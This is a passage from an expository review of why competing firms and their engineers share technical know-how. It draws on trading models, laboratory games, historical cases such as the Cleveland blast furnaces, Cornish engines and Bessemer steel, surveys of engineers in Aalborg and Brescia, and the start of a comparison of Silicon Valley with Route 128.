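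This is better evidence for the model than a comparison between industries, because the firms, the engineers and much of the know-how were the same before and after. But the evidence comes from pilot interviews, and the engineers may have been describing a rule that their managers or lawyers imposed before every bid. Such a rule would make sense if ΔR rises, but then the pause would be weak evidence of how engineers judge individual requests.

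Some know-how takes unusual insight or a major research effort to produce, and a competent rival cannot reproduce it whenever it needs to. Von Hippel thinks ΔR can then exceed R for years, so trading may never be in the firm's interest. Schrader found that steelmakers could safely share cost savings, but he makes an exception for a saving large enough to let a rival cut its price below what others can match.

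ΔR is zero between firms that do not compete. Electric and gas utilities serve different regions, and von Hippel found in interviews that they shared know-how extensively. ΔR can even be negative. Makers of computer networks or compact discs may sell more if they all follow one standard, and chemical firms have reason to tell each other about the hazards of dioxin. When ΔR is negative, a firm hurts itself by withholding know-how, so it faces no dilemma.

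ΔR can also be zero between direct competitors, at least for a time. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, consider an industry in which a new process coexists with an older, more expensive one. Suppose the old plants need $100 a ton to keep running, the new plants can produce for $80 including the cost of capital, and there are too few new plants to supply the market. The price stays at $100 and each new plant earns $20 a ton. If one new firm finds a way to save another $5 and tells a second, both earn $25, and the first earns what it would have earned by keeping the secret. This lasts only while something limits the spread of the new process, such as a shortage of people who can build and run it. Once firms can build new plants freely, these push out the old ones, the price falls to the new cost, and a cost advantage over other new plants becomes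 worth protecting. The argument also assumes that no firm is big enough to move the price by itself.

Von Hippel expects firms to form trading clubs for a similar reason. If every firm in an industry learns how to cut costs, the price falls and customers get most of the benefit. If only the members of a club learn how, they can also take sales from outsiders. He suggests that American or Japanese chip makers might therefore trade with firms from their own country and refuse to trade with foreign ones.

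### Pairs, groups and luck

Carter (1989), in *Knowhow trading as economic exchange*, analysed know-how trading as barter between long-term partners who choose each other and exchange what one of them already knows. Trading in pairs gives away less of a firm's competitive advantage than telling a conference audience would, though the firm still loses some. Carter also argues that barter suits ideas better than ordinary goods. One difference is that a farmer who swaps a sheep no longer has it, whereas an engineer who explains a furnace setting can still use it, so even a lopsided swap may leave both sides ahead.

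Larger groups have to decide what to do about cheats. In *Technology-Trading Coalitions in Supergames*, Eaton and Eswaran (1997) showed that rivals can keep trading in a repeated game, and that expelling a cheat and carrying on without it supports trading better than breaking up the group. An expelled cheat has to compete alone against firms that still pool what they learn, whereas if the group breaks up, the cheat is no worse off than anyone else. Carrying on is also better for the other members, so they are more likely to do it. Eaton and Eswaran add that the groups may be small.

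Research results also vary in size. In Eaton and Eswaran (2001), *Know-how sharing with stochastic innovations*, each of two firms gets a random improvement in every period, and this randomness makes sharing harder to sustain. Using von Hippel's payoffs again, let R average 10, ΔR average 4 and δ be 0.5. Each future exchange is worth 6 on average, so all future exchanges together are worth 6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 6 today. A firm will then share an improvement that costs it 5 to share, but will keep one that costs it 7, even if that ends the relationship.

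Firms that foresee this may do better to let each other keep the occasional big result to themselves. Eaton and Eswaran found equilibria of this general kind, in which firms share in some periods and not in others. They also found that firms are more likely to share small improvements than large ones if they can share part of an improvement, but not necessarily if they must share all of it or none.

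### Ideas that build on each other

So far this section has treated know-how as finished, but engineers also discuss half-worked-out ideas, and each may need the other to get any further. Economists have modelled such a conversation as a game in which two competitors take turns, and each can have the next idea only if the other has honestly shared the last one.

Suppose the latest idea is worth v, and each new idea is worth a fraction b of the one before. The chance that the other firm comes up with the next idea is p, and the two firms compete for a share θ of their customers. A firm that keeps the latest idea to itself gains θv from its edge with the customers they share. If it shares the idea, the ideas still to come are worth v × pb/(1 − pb) on average, but it profits from them only with the 1 − θ of customers it has to itself. The conversation therefore continues if pb is at least θ.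 With b at 0.95 and p at one half, rivals can keep talking as long as they compete for no more than 47.5 per cent of their customers.

In this model, a player is honest because a misled rival can't improve on the idea and hand it back. This differs from sharing in the hope of a returned favour. If the rival's ideas did not depend on the player's, the player could lie and still collect honest answers. The threat of refusing further help would not stop him, because the model assumes that nobody discovers a lie until the conversation is over.

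Passing the result on to a third firm is less attractive. The two engineers gave away one idea at a time, but someone who opens a conversation with a newcomer hands over everything at once, hoping to get one more idea back. With θ at 0.1 and the other values as before, a player passes on a result built from up to six successive ideas and keeps one built from seven or more. Rough ideas may therefore spread through a whole industry while well-developed ones stay with the few people who worked them out. More able players build longer chains of ideas, so their best results reach this limit sooner and tend to spread to fewer people.

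The calculation simplifies heavily by assuming that the firms stand in a line, that each talks only to its neighbours, and that the finished idea contains everything that led up to it. In practice an engineer can describe what he achieved without saying how. But the prediction could not come from von Hippel's model, in which firms start with complete secrets and decide separately whether to trade each one.

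Hellmann and Perotti (2011), in *The Circulation of Ideas in Firms and Markets*, also start from incomplete ideas and ask where people will develop them. An inventor needs to find someone who has the missing piece, and anyone he asks might steal the idea. In an open market, ideas circulate widely and get completed, but inventors who expect theft generate too few. A firm can make it safe for its employees to talk to each other, but fewer people there might have the missing piece. They conclude that firms and markets depend on each other: firms are better at generating ideas, and some ideas that fit badly inside the firm leave with employees who start their own companies. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that where ideas are plentiful, inventors may share them even without a contract to protect them.

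### Laboratory games

An engineer's decision not to share is hard to observe in the field, but experimenters can observe such decisions by having volunteers play a sharing game for money. *Initiating private-collective innovation* (Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger, 2010) uses such a game to study whether an innovator will share first, before there is any community or custom of returning favours. The players move one after the other, and a player can profit exclusively from what he received only if he does not share in turn.

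Gächter and his co-authors found that sharing knowledge is a coordination game with more than one stable outcome. Whether people share depends on what each expects the other to do as well as on the payoffs, so sharing is fragile. In some situations the players shared more than theory predicted, which the researchers attribute partly to a sense of fairness. Their game represents open-source software, where knowledge becomes public once both sides have shared it. But steelmakers who swapped answers could keep them from everyone else, so they gave up less by sharing.

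Expectations also mattered when the players were competitors. In *Cutthroats or comrades* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2016), players acted as rival fund managers who shared investment ideas until chance or one of the managers ended the exchange. Managers shared more when the rival was both able and likely to share in return. *Expectations of reciprocity when competitors share information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2020) separated these two factors and found that a player's belief in the rival's intention to reciprocate mattered more than the rival's ability to do so. Schrader's steel managers were similarly influenced more by the return they expected than by the caller's technical knowledge.

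The players in these games kept their own winnings and bore their own losses, whereas a steel mill engineer who takes a rival's call is deciding whether to share know-how that belongs to the firm.

### The engineer's own payoff

In firm-level models, the decision-maker cares about R and ΔR, but an engineer usually has little stake in either. If bonuses and shares give him 0.1% of his firm's profit, an answer that costs the firm $500,000 costs him $500. In return, he gains a contact who can help with his next problem, and he gets the credit at work when it is solved. He also becomes better known among people who may one day hire him. He may therefore benefit from trades that the firm would refuse.

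Von Hippel thinks the engineer's interests and his employer's may still coincide. An engineer who wants other firms to value him should be helpful but not give away vital secrets, because nobody wants to hire someone who habitually betrays his employer. This argument assumes that other firms would see such a disclosure as betrayal. The recipient might simply remember the engineer as generous, especially if the recipient did not realise how valuable the secret was.

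An engineer may also share too little. He risks his job if he gives away something that turns out to matter, while a useful answer he gets in return mostly benefits his employer. He will therefore refuse some requests that the firm would want him to grant, particularly if it officially forbids trading but tolerates it in practice.

Managers have trouble correcting either mistake. Carter points out that informal trading happens "off the books", so a firm can hardly evaluate or manage it. A manager may hear of a disclosure that went wrong, as the minimill's sales department did, but is much less likely to hear about calls engineers never returned.

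## Have whole industries advanced by sharing openly?

Several industries have made large technical advances while competing firms openly shared their results, usually for a decade or two. The best-documented cases are English blast furnaces, Cornish mine engines, and American power looms and steel mills. Owners and engineers in these industries shared information deliberately, rather than letting it slip in conversation. Economists disagree about how open the firms were and why sharing did not ruin their profits.

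### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

*Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) studies ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England between 1850 and 1875. A blast furnace makes iron by burning coke with the ore in a stream of air blown in near the bottom. The ironmakers found that they needed less fuel if they built the furnace taller or heated the air more before blowing it in. In a taller furnace, the rising gases have longer to warm the ore and coke coming down, and hotter air supplies heat that would otherwise come from burning more coke.

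Nobody knew in advance how far to take either change. Engineers had no working theory of the blast furnace and could only extrapolate from existing furnaces. The firms spent little on research as such and learned mainly by building. A firm that needed a new furnace could copy the best proven design or try a somewhat taller, hotter one that might work badly.

If the bolder furnace turned out cheaper to run, its design and operating results became available to other firms, including those only thinking of entering the industry. Firms shared this information in talks to engineering societies, articles in technical journals and private conversation. Patents did not stand in the way, and the next firm to build started from the successful furnace and went a little further. Over the 25 years, furnace height and blast temperature rose in many small steps, and fuel consumption and costs fell.

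Allen found it "extremely puzzling" that firms would help possible newcomers. Faster progress lowers the price of iron, which reduces the income of the firm that shared its results. In von Hippel's summary, Allen offered three possible explanations. People may have given up some profit for recognition, the firms may have been unable to keep their results secret anyway, or special conditions may have made disclosure profitable.

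Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, revisits Allen's case and stresses two such conditions. First, independent consulting engineers designed the furnaces and moved from firm to firm, so a published success helped an engineer win his next commission. (An engineer would also have carried what he learned at one firm to the next, which makes secrecy look hopeless.) Second, most of the ironmakers owned ore mines or held mining rights in the district. Their ore became more valuable as the district's furnaces improved on average, and a single good furnace could do little to raise its value. So an ironmaker who helped a neighbour build a better furnace got some of the benefit back through his mine.

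### Were the ironmakers holding something back?

Von Hippel suspects that the Cleveland firms traded their best know-how privately and published only secrets that had gone stale. If so, newcomers learned nothing valuable, and Allen's puzzle about why firms would help them disappears. Allen worked from published articles and records of meetings, which cannot show what a firm kept to itself.

This is a fair objection to Allen's evidence, but von Hippel has no direct evidence for his own version either. He infers it from how firms behaved a century later. Dates could help settle the matter. If other firms were building to a new design before its results appeared in print, the ironmakers had probably shared it privately first. If other firms copied it only afterwards, they probably learned of it from the publication.

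The two accounts may also be closer than they look. In a 2017 version of their paper, Bessen and Nuvolari note that often only a small community has the skill to use what somebody shares. A Cleveland engineer would have learned much more from an article on a new furnace than an outsider would. A firm that published openly could therefore, in practice, still be sharing mainly with people who might later share something in return. But a newcomer could have acquired the necessary skill by hiring one of the consulting engineers.

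### Cornish pumping engines

Cornwall's mines are a better test, because the sharing there was regular and left a long numerical record. The copper and tin mines flooded, and the steam engines that pumped them out burned coal shipped from Wales at great expense. Engineers therefore judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. An engine that burned 100 bushels to raise 10 million pounds of water 300 feet had a duty of 30 million.

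Thomas Newcomen's type of engine, the standard design for much of the eighteenth century, wasted fuel because the cylinder had to heat up and cool down at every stroke. Even improved versions reached a duty of only 7 to 10 million. James Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel and reached 18 million at first and later 26 million. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They charged each mine a yearly royalty equal to a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. A mine that got 26 million instead of 10 million paid a royalty equal to a little over half its remaining coal bill.

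Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, traces how the mine owners came to resent this. The royalties were highest in winter, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least, and the owners did not know how much they owed until it was due. Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, also covered any engine with a separate condenser, and the partners refused to license it to local engineers who had made their own improvements. Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, could not take it much further. Some mines installed engines in defiance of the patent, but the courts upheld it in 1799. When it expired the next year, Cornish orders to Boulton and Watt stopped.

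For about ten years after the patent ended, the owners saved on royalties but neglected their engines. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers, whom the Cornish called captains, started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the technical details, operating procedures and duty of each engine. They wanted good methods to spread quickly and the engineers to compete. Joel Lean, a respected captain, compiled the journal, and his family kept it going after his death. It ran until 1904. Around the time it started, the engineer Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine. He did not patent it and let others copy it, and it became the basis of what engineers everywhere called the Cornish engine.

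Performance then improved greatly. In an 1844 treatise on the engine, William Pole reported that since 1821 average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. He attributed this to higher steam pressure, larger boilers, better protection against heat loss and many small refinements. They had come so gradually, he wrote, that it was hard to say who had made them.

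The way the mines raised money gave the owners a reason to share. Investors usually divided a mining venture into 64 shares, and many of them held shares in several mines. Someone with one share in each of ten similar mines gained ten times as much from a fuel saving that all ten adopted as from one that a single mine kept secret. Cheaper pumping also raised the value of Cornish ore in general, as better furnaces had done in Cleveland. The engineers worked on commission and had their own reason to share, since a high figure in the *Reporter* was good advertising.

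Cornish engineers also largely stopped taking out patents. The county accounted for 9.4 per cent of British steam-engine patents between 1698 and 1812, but only 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852, when the Cornish engine developed. Mine owners gave them little reason to patent. When Arthur Woolf offered his patented two-cylinder engine in return for a share of the fuel savings, much as Boulton and Watt had done, most owners waited for the patent to run out in 1818. Woolf did not patent the valve he invented in 1823. An engine that James Sims patented in 1841 was among the best in the *Reporter*, but other mines preferred not to install it.

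Von Hippel's objection has less force here than in Cleveland, because monthly figures on working engines can hardly have been old news. It is less clear how much of the rise in duty the *Reporter* caused. Nuvolari thinks that publication sped up progress, and the timing fits. But high-pressure steam reached the mines at almost the same time, and the mines were expanding, which mattered because most improvements came in with new engines. After the 1850s the industry shrank and average duty slowly declined, although the *Reporter* kept appearing for another half century. The published comparisons were probably most useful while the mines were still buying new engines on which engineers could try new ideas.

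### Why sharing did not destroy profits

Ore holdings and shares in several mines explain what firms gained by sharing. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that firms lost little by it because older, costlier producers set the price as long as something limits use of the new process. In Cornwall the limit was the number of good mining sites, and in weaving and steel it was the number of people who knew how to build and run the new machinery.

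Anyone making this argument also has to explain why firms did not patent their improvements and sell licences. In the earlier example, the firm that found a way to save another $5 a ton could patent it and split the gain by charging its rival $2.50 a ton. Sharing the idea freely would earn no fees, so it makes sense only if licences are expensive to negotiate, or if both firms expect a long run of improvements and would rather not bargain over each one.

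Once the new plants have taken over the market, the same firm earns $5 a ton by keeping the saving to itself and nothing by sharing it. In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, the patent is worth more than four times as much at this stage as before. Sharing should therefore stop at about the time the old technology disappears.

American power looms are a good example of this. In 1817 the mechanic William Gilmour got a loom working, and its design became the industry standard. He did not patent it, and he charged a fellow mechanic $10 for the drawings. Cotton manufacturers later collected $1,500 to reward him. The Boston Manufacturing Company did patent its looms, but it charged a one-time fee of only $15 for the right to use one, while a loom in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. In 1823 it stopped selling licences except to closely related companies and used its machine shop to equip its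 own group's mills. Some of the exchange was barter, as when the company's founder, Francis Cabot Lowell, offered another mill the use of his looms if he could copy its machinery.

Weaving a yard of coarse cloth took about 40 minutes on a handloom but only about 8 minutes on a power loom in 1835, mostly because of inventions that nobody had patented or whose patents nobody enforced. By 1833 power looms had driven out handlooms and British imports of coarse cloth. The number of loom patents jumped around then, and inventors patented all the significant weaving inventions of the 1840s and 1850s.

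### Bessemer steel

The American steel industry also shared a great deal, but under contract. Henry Bessemer's process made steel by blowing air through molten iron, and Americans used it mainly to make railway rails. Two groups held patents that blocked each other, and in 1866 they pooled them. A firm that took a licence paid $5,000 and a royalty of about $5 a ton. In return it got plans for a plant and could send two people to train at the pool's works in Troy, New York. Its staff could keep visiting Troy, and it had to open its own plant to the other members.

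The mills went well beyond these terms. Their leading engineers met often, and one of them, John Fritz, remembered the group as "a band of loving brothers". Technical staff moved from mill to mill. Between 1874 and 1877 Alexander Holley, who designed most of the plants, wrote 15 to 20 technical reports for the licensees. The gap between the price of a ton of steel rail and the cost of the pig iron in it fell from $122 in 1867 to $27 in 1877.

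In 1877 the mills formed a new pool, which limited its patents to firms already making Bessemer steel. By then American steel had 57 per cent of the rail market, up from less than 1 per cent ten years earlier. Bessen and Nuvolari treat 1877 as the end of the sharing and more or less the end of competition from older products, but Meyer, in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, dates the episode from 1866 to 1885.

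Steel fits the theory only roughly. Iron rails still had a large part of the market when the mills closed their pool to newcomers, and profits did not fade as the theory predicts. The Edgar Thomson works earned 130 per cent on its capital in 1881. The mills had also tried to fix production quotas in 1875, which is not how firms with no influence on the price behave. Cornwall does not fit neatly either. It produced about two thirds of the world's copper in the 1820s, and its output was growing, so cheaper pumping may well have pushed the price down. Some of the mines still made fortunes. Dolcoath reported its engines more than any other mine for which Bessen and Nuvolari give figures, and it paid its investors about £20 for every pound they had put in. Among the other six mines, though, the two that reported least earned the most, so there is no sign that reporting made a mine rich.

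Cornwall's episode also ended differently from the other two. In weaving and steel, more people learned to run the machinery, the new process took over and firms began to compete in earnest. The Cornish engineers never stopped sharing, but copper from new deposits overseas undercut the mines, and the county's share of world copper fell to 10 per cent in the 1860s and 3 per cent in the 1870s.

### When firms share openly

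First, trying out an idea was expensive in all these industries. An engineer who wanted to know whether a taller furnace would work had to build one, because there was no theory to predict the result. If twenty firms each build a furnace every ten years, a firm in a district that shares results learns from twenty trials a decade instead of one.

Improvements also built on one another. A firm that published a better design could expect others to extend it, and could then use their extensions. Sharing works less well for an invention that is complete when it appears, because the inventor gives away everything and can expect little back.

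Finally, the firms could make money without secrets. Their profits came from ore in the ground, shares in neighbouring mines, prices that older producers kept high, or staff with rare skills. This seems to be the most important condition for sharing. When it no longer held in weaving, the sharing largely stopped, even though machinery was still expensive to try out and inventors were still improving one another's work.

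Allen guessed that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions in the nineteenth century. The evidence for that is thin. Historians picked these industries because their firms shared so much, and industries that met the same conditions but shared little would have left less to study.

American steelmaking in the 1920s came close to being an industry that advanced by sharing openly. Car makers wanted wide steel sheet, and *Open versus closed innovation* (Aylen, 2010) compares two firms that raced to build a mill that could roll it continuously. Armco fenced and guarded its site at Ashland, Kentucky, and let in no visitors for three and a half years. Its mill reportedly cost $10 million and still rolled separate sheets, which had to be reheated repeatedly. Columbia Steel, at Butler, Pennsylvania, worked closely with the company that built its rolling equipment.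 That company had already tried out the crucial bearings on a copper mill. Columbia's mill started up in 1926, cost about a fifth as much as Armco's and set the pattern for the next 80 years. Aylen warns against drawing too much from one pair of firms, since Columbia's engineers may simply have been better designers.

The trials were as costly as any in Cleveland, and the mill combined many earlier improvements. But Columbia was open with its suppliers, who did not sell steel sheet, and there is no sign that it shared anything with Armco. Both firms wanted the same customers, and whoever held the patents could charge everyone else. In 1927 Armco bought Columbia for close to $20 million, took over its patents and sold licences worldwide. Secrecy faded as the technology spread, and American mills were soon publishing detailed accounts of their equipment and welcoming visitors.

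## What do engineers learn from contacts at other firms?

Engineers who talk with friends at other firms mostly learn general information, and a minority also learn technical details of new products. The ironmasters and mine captains who shared openly chose what to publish, whereas in a private conversation the individual engineer chooses what to reveal. Researchers disagree about how much engineers reveal this way.

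### Secrets or small talk

Many writers on industrial clusters (groups of firms in one industry near each other) believe that friendships between engineers carry valuable know-how from firm to firm and so give the whole cluster an advantage. Two early studies of the wireless industry around Aalborg, in northern Denmark, described such friendships among technical staff at different firms, who lent each other test equipment and spare parts and phoned former colleagues or fellow students about small technical problems, although their managers disapproved. According to the earlier study, from 1988, these contacts were very important to the rise of the local industry.

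Breschi and Lissoni (2001), in *Localised knowledge spillovers vs. innovative milieux*, doubt that engineers learn much from such contacts. They expect an engineer to share only "small ideas" that do not endanger his firm's more strategic know-how. He may talk openly with people at competing firms, but he stays loyal to his own and keeps to generalities. Former colleagues are especially good at keeping to these limits, because each knows what he can fairly ask and what the other can safely answer.

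Breschi and Lissoni add that a rival may learn little even from frank talk. Firms that work together for years, as a manufacturer does with its suppliers and customers, develop their own vocabulary and working habits, which they compare to a codebook. A competitor's engineer may hear everything and still not know how to use it. They think such a group of firms can even lose an occasional knowledgeable employee to a local rival without revealing much.

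Part of Breschi and Lissoni's evidence comes from von Hippel and Schrader, who found that the engineers they studied held back what mattered most to their firms. The disagreement is therefore about how much the small ideas are worth and how often engineers share more than those. Breschi and Lissoni also distrust open interviews, because managers and engineers have so often heard that local culture makes a region inventive that they repeat it to researchers as their own experience.

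### Wireless engineers around Aalborg

In *Knowledge flows through informal contacts in industrial clusters*, Dahl and Pedersen (2004) tested the two views by asking the Aalborg engineers, because managers cannot know what their staff hear from friends. At the end of 2001 they sent 791 questionnaires to 19 wireless firms and got 346 back. They defined an informal contact as someone at another firm in the cluster with whom the engineer had a social relationship outside any formal agreement between the two firms.

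| What the engineers reported | Share of the relevant group | Share of all who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one informal contact | 76% of all | 76% |
| Gained knowledge they used in their job | 41% of those with a contact | 30% |
| Gained general knowledge | over 80% of the gainers | about 24% |
| Rated what they gained as of medium or high value | over 60% of the gainers | almost 20% |
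| Gained technical knowledge about new products | over 30% of the gainers | about 9% |

Dahl and Pedersen conclude that engineers do pass on know-how specific to their firms, including some that the firms would probably want to keep from competitors. Nine per cent of the engineers who answered the questionnaire had learned technical details of new products, which is about thirty engineers in a cluster of about 35 firms. Even if none of the engineers who didn't answer had learned such details, the share would still be 4 per cent of all who received the questionnaire.

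The figures do not show how much the source firms lost. The engineers rated how useful the knowledge was to their own work, and a tip can save one engineer a week without harming his friend's employer. Technical knowledge about a new product may also be something any customer could learn by taking the product apart. The published totals also don't show whether the engineers who learned about new products found the knowledge useful. The two groups, a little over 30 per cent and a little over 60 per cent of the gainers, need not overlap, though it would be odd if they didn't.

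Dahl and Pedersen asked engineers about information they had received, whereas Schrader had asked steel managers about help they gave. Dahl and Pedersen think receiving information is easier for a loyal employee to admit, so their question probably drew more honest answers. But an engineer who receives know-how often can't tell whether his friend should have shared it.

The sample may lean towards more sociable engineers and more relaxed firms. Managers at only 19 of the local industry association's 25 member firms agreed to recommend the survey to their engineers. Fewer than half of those engineers replied, and engineers with friends across the industry may have found the questions more interesting.

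### Former colleagues and classmates

Of the engineers with contacts, 66 per cent were in touch with former colleagues, 50 per cent with former classmates and 47 per cent with private friends (respondents could tick more than one). Almost half of all the engineers had studied at Aalborg University. Their average age was 33, and their average time in their current jobs was about two and a half years. Many of them had therefore met before they worked for competing firms.

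Engineers who had changed jobs more often than average were about as likely to have a contact as the others (78 per cent against 75, a difference that chance could easily produce). This can happen even if former colleagues are the main contacts, because each departure gives a contact to the person who stays as well as to the one who leaves. An engineer who never moves can therefore still know people at several firms.

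Time in the cluster mattered more. Among engineers who had worked there for two years or less, 68 per cent had a contact, compared with 82 per cent of those who had been there longer. The more experienced engineers were not significantly more likely to learn something useful, but 71 per cent of those who did rated it as of medium or high value, against 50 per cent of the newer engineers who did. Dahl and Pedersen attribute this to experienced engineers knowing whom to ask.

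Engineers also made friends through joint projects between firms. Of those who had worked on one with another local firm, 87 per cent had an informal contact, compared with 73 per cent of the rest. *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters* (Dahl and Pedersen, 2003), an earlier version of the study, describes one large project. In 1988 two competing phone makers, Dancall and Cetelco, set up a joint company to develop a phone for GSM, the new European mobile standard. Each planned to add its own features and then compete with the other. By 1992 both were among the first firms in the world with a GSM phone.

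About 16 per cent of the engineers had a non-compete clause, which restricts them from joining a rival for some time after they leave. Of these, 63 per cent still had an informal contact, against 79 per cent of engineers without a clause. Dahl and Pedersen take the clause as a sign of a generally strict employer and conclude that strict firms succeed in limiting contact. But engineers with a clause may instead have been warier of admitting, on a form their manager had recommended, that they had friends at other firms.

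Engineers seem to learn less from informal contacts at universities than from those at other firms. *Knowledge flows through social networks in a cluster*, another survey of a wireless cluster, found that engineers had fewer informal contacts with university researchers than with other firms' engineers, and less often learned something from the university contacts.

### Mechanical engineers around Brescia

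Lissoni had meanwhile surveyed electronic and mechanical engineers in four industries around Brescia, in northern Italy, and reached the opposite conclusion, that technical discussions between engineers at different firms do not go beyond general information. Dahl and Pedersen report that 30 per cent of the engineers he surveyed had some relationship with an engineer at another firm, and that 60 per cent of those relationships involved technical discussion, equivalent to about 18 per cent of the engineers. In 27 per cent of the relationships the two sides exchanged only general suggestions, and in 15 per cent they discussed current projects.

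Dahl and Pedersen give several reasons for the difference. The Aalborg firms were close together and shared one core technology, so an engineer at one could probably understand the problems at another. Lissoni's firms were in several industries and spread over a larger area. Their technology was also more mature, which gave engineers less reason to ask outsiders what was coming next.

These reasons explain well why more engineers had contacts in Aalborg. The two surveys found similar results on what the contacts talked about, so that needs no such explanation. About 12 per cent of the Aalborg engineers with a contact had gained technical knowledge about new products, while 15 per cent of the Brescia relationships included talk about current projects. The measures differ, since one counts engineers and the other relationships, and a current project is not the same as a new product. Still,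 both suggest that roughly one contact in seven or eight involves matters a firm might care about. Lissoni considered this share low enough to call the talk general, while Dahl and Pedersen thought it too high to neglect.

Know-how also spreads unevenly, which averages like these don't show. Elisa Giuliani's 2007 study of wine clusters in Italy and Chile found that wineries did business with most of their neighbours, but technical advice passed mainly within a smaller group of firms with strong technical staff, and weaker wineries nearby got little of it. This fits the pattern in steel, where engineers preferred to help people who could help them later. It also supports Breschi and Lissoni's point that living near knowledgeable people is not enough to learn from them.

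### How researchers decide what to tell

Neither survey of engineers shows how they decide what to tell outsiders. For *Gérez le paradoxe de vos laboratoires*, Bouty (1998) interviewed 38 industrial researchers at 13 firms in six industries and collected 118 stories of exchanges with outsiders. What the researchers shared depended on whether they thought the information was secret, whether it was theirs to tell, and who was asking.

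Employment contracts were little help in deciding what to keep secret, since some of them called everything confidential. Researchers used their own judgement. One researcher never discussed manufacturing processes with outsiders, because that was where firms in his field tried to outdo each other. Another saw little harm in saying which topics his firm was working on. He said the large companies all chose topics in much the same way, so more than one was usually working on any promising topic.

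Researchers also kept quiet about things that might have been harmless. One said he would refuse to answer even the simplest question about a colleague's project, because he didn't know which parts were secret. The colleague, who ran the project, sometimes shared information if he got enough in return. Age also made a difference. A young researcher told Bouty that his company never helped outsiders, while an older one in the same laboratory had let people from another firm run experiments there, at first without asking for anything directly in return.

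Researchers then considered who was asking. The closer two researchers were, the more they were willing to exchange, and some sent strangers to the sales department even for published data. One said that if he didn't like the look of somebody, he forgot the phone number. Bouty (2000) concluded in *Interpersonal and interaction influences on informal resource exchanges between R&D researchers* that researchers exchange strategic resources only with acquaintances they trust. Schrader, by contrast, found that friendship made no difference among steel managers once somebody had asked for help. Requests from strangers may have been too rare in steel for a difference to show.

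The researchers Bouty interviewed said they never knowingly gave away anything confidential, which supports the idea that engineers are loyal. But each of them decided what counted as confidential, so the rule is almost impossible to break knowingly. A researcher who tells a trusted friend about a new material has already decided that doing so is harmless. His employer might disagree, so he can leak while believing he is loyal. People also seldom volunteer stories against themselves, and in the stories Bouty quotes, mostly less experienced colleagues said too much.

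### Know-how that somebody has to show

Some know-how is hard to pass on even when both sides want to. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists in British laboratories who were trying to build a TEA laser in the early 1970s. In this kind of gas laser, an electric discharge crosses the tube instead of running along it, and the gas is at ordinary air pressure instead of far below it. The laboratories could read published descriptions of how to build one.

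Every laboratory that got a laser working had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one, and none did it from written sources alone. Contact with a go-between who had read about the laser or talked with its builders, but had not built one, was not enough. Even good contacts did not guarantee success, and some scientists struggled for a long time after talking freely with people who had a working laser.

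Part of the reason is that the builders did not know everything that made their lasers work. A circuit diagram, for example, shows which parts connect but not how long the wires are, and in this laser long wires between the capacitors and the electrodes could spoil the discharge. A visitor who copied a working machine's layout would get the short wires even if neither side knew they mattered.

Once somebody realised it, "keep those wires short" was easy to write down. Breschi and Lissoni argue more generally that knowledge isn't tacit in itself, and that much depends on how well the two people already understand each other. Two experienced builders can settle a problem in a letter that would mean nothing to a newcomer. Their argument fits the wires better than it fits skills such as a furnace operator's ear for a bad melt, which people can't put into words even when they share a vocabulary.

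### Know-how that fits in a sentence

Other know-how can be passed on in one sentence. The waferboard engineers learned from a remark about how wet the wood was, which they could use because they already ran the machine.

News that an approach works can be even shorter, and it may be more useful. Suppose a team has eight equally promising ways to solve a problem, only one of them works, and each takes three months to try. Trying them one at a time takes thirteen and a half months on average. If a friend at another firm mentions that one of the eight failed there, the team saves a month and a half on average. If he mentions which one succeeded, the team saves ten and a half months on average, even if he doesn't explain how to do it. The saving is larger still if the team would otherwise have dropped the problem because it doubted that any of the eight could work.

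News that an approach works is less useful if the approach is hard to carry out. A laboratory that heard of a working TEA laser knew that building one was worth the effort, but it still had to get its own to work. Know-how that fits in one sentence is therefore most useful between firms with similar skills, which are also the firms most likely to be competitors.

A go-between was little use to the laser builders, but anybody can report that a certain method worked, including a supplier or recruiter who doesn't understand it. Friendship still helps, because a team is more likely to spend three months trying a method on the word of somebody it trusts.

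This makes the surveys a weaker guide to what firms lose. Dahl and Pedersen offered their engineers "general knowledge" and technical knowledge as separate answers, and an engineer who had heard only which approach a competitor had chosen might well have ticked "general". So the large share of general knowledge in both surveys does not show that the talk was harmless, though Breschi and Lissoni's argument assumes it does. To find out, researchers would have to ask engineers what they did differently after the conversation.

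## Did open talk between engineers set Silicon Valley apart from Route 128?

Open talk between engineers probably helped Silicon Valley adapt faster than Route 128, the electronics district around Boston, but nobody can say how much of the difference it explains. People in Silicon Valley also changed jobs more often, under a law that kept employers from stopping them, and the two regions had started in different industries.

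Both districts grew out of military spending after the Second World War and research at nearby universities, mainly Stanford in California and MIT in Massachusetts. Route 128, named after the ring road around Boston, was the larger of the two in 1970. Its best-known firms made minicomputers, machines the size of a cabinet that cost far less than a mainframe. Silicon Valley was best known for chips. Both regions had trouble in the 1980s, as the Californian chip makers faced foreign competition and the Boston firms' customers moved to smaller computers. Silicon Valley soon recovered, but the minicomputer makers were still laying people off in the early 1990s.

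The table's job totals for 1970 and 1990 come from a 1994 Los Angeles Times article, *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*. The other figures come from *Inside-Out* (1996) by AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional development whose work began the debate.

| Measure | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| High-tech jobs, 1970 | 60,000 | over 90,000 |
| High-tech jobs, 1990 | 265,000 | 150,000 |
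| New technology jobs, 1975 to 1990 | about 150,000 | about 50,000 |
| Electronics exports, 1990 | over $11 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Firms among the 100 fastest-growing in US electronics, 1990 | 39 | 4 |
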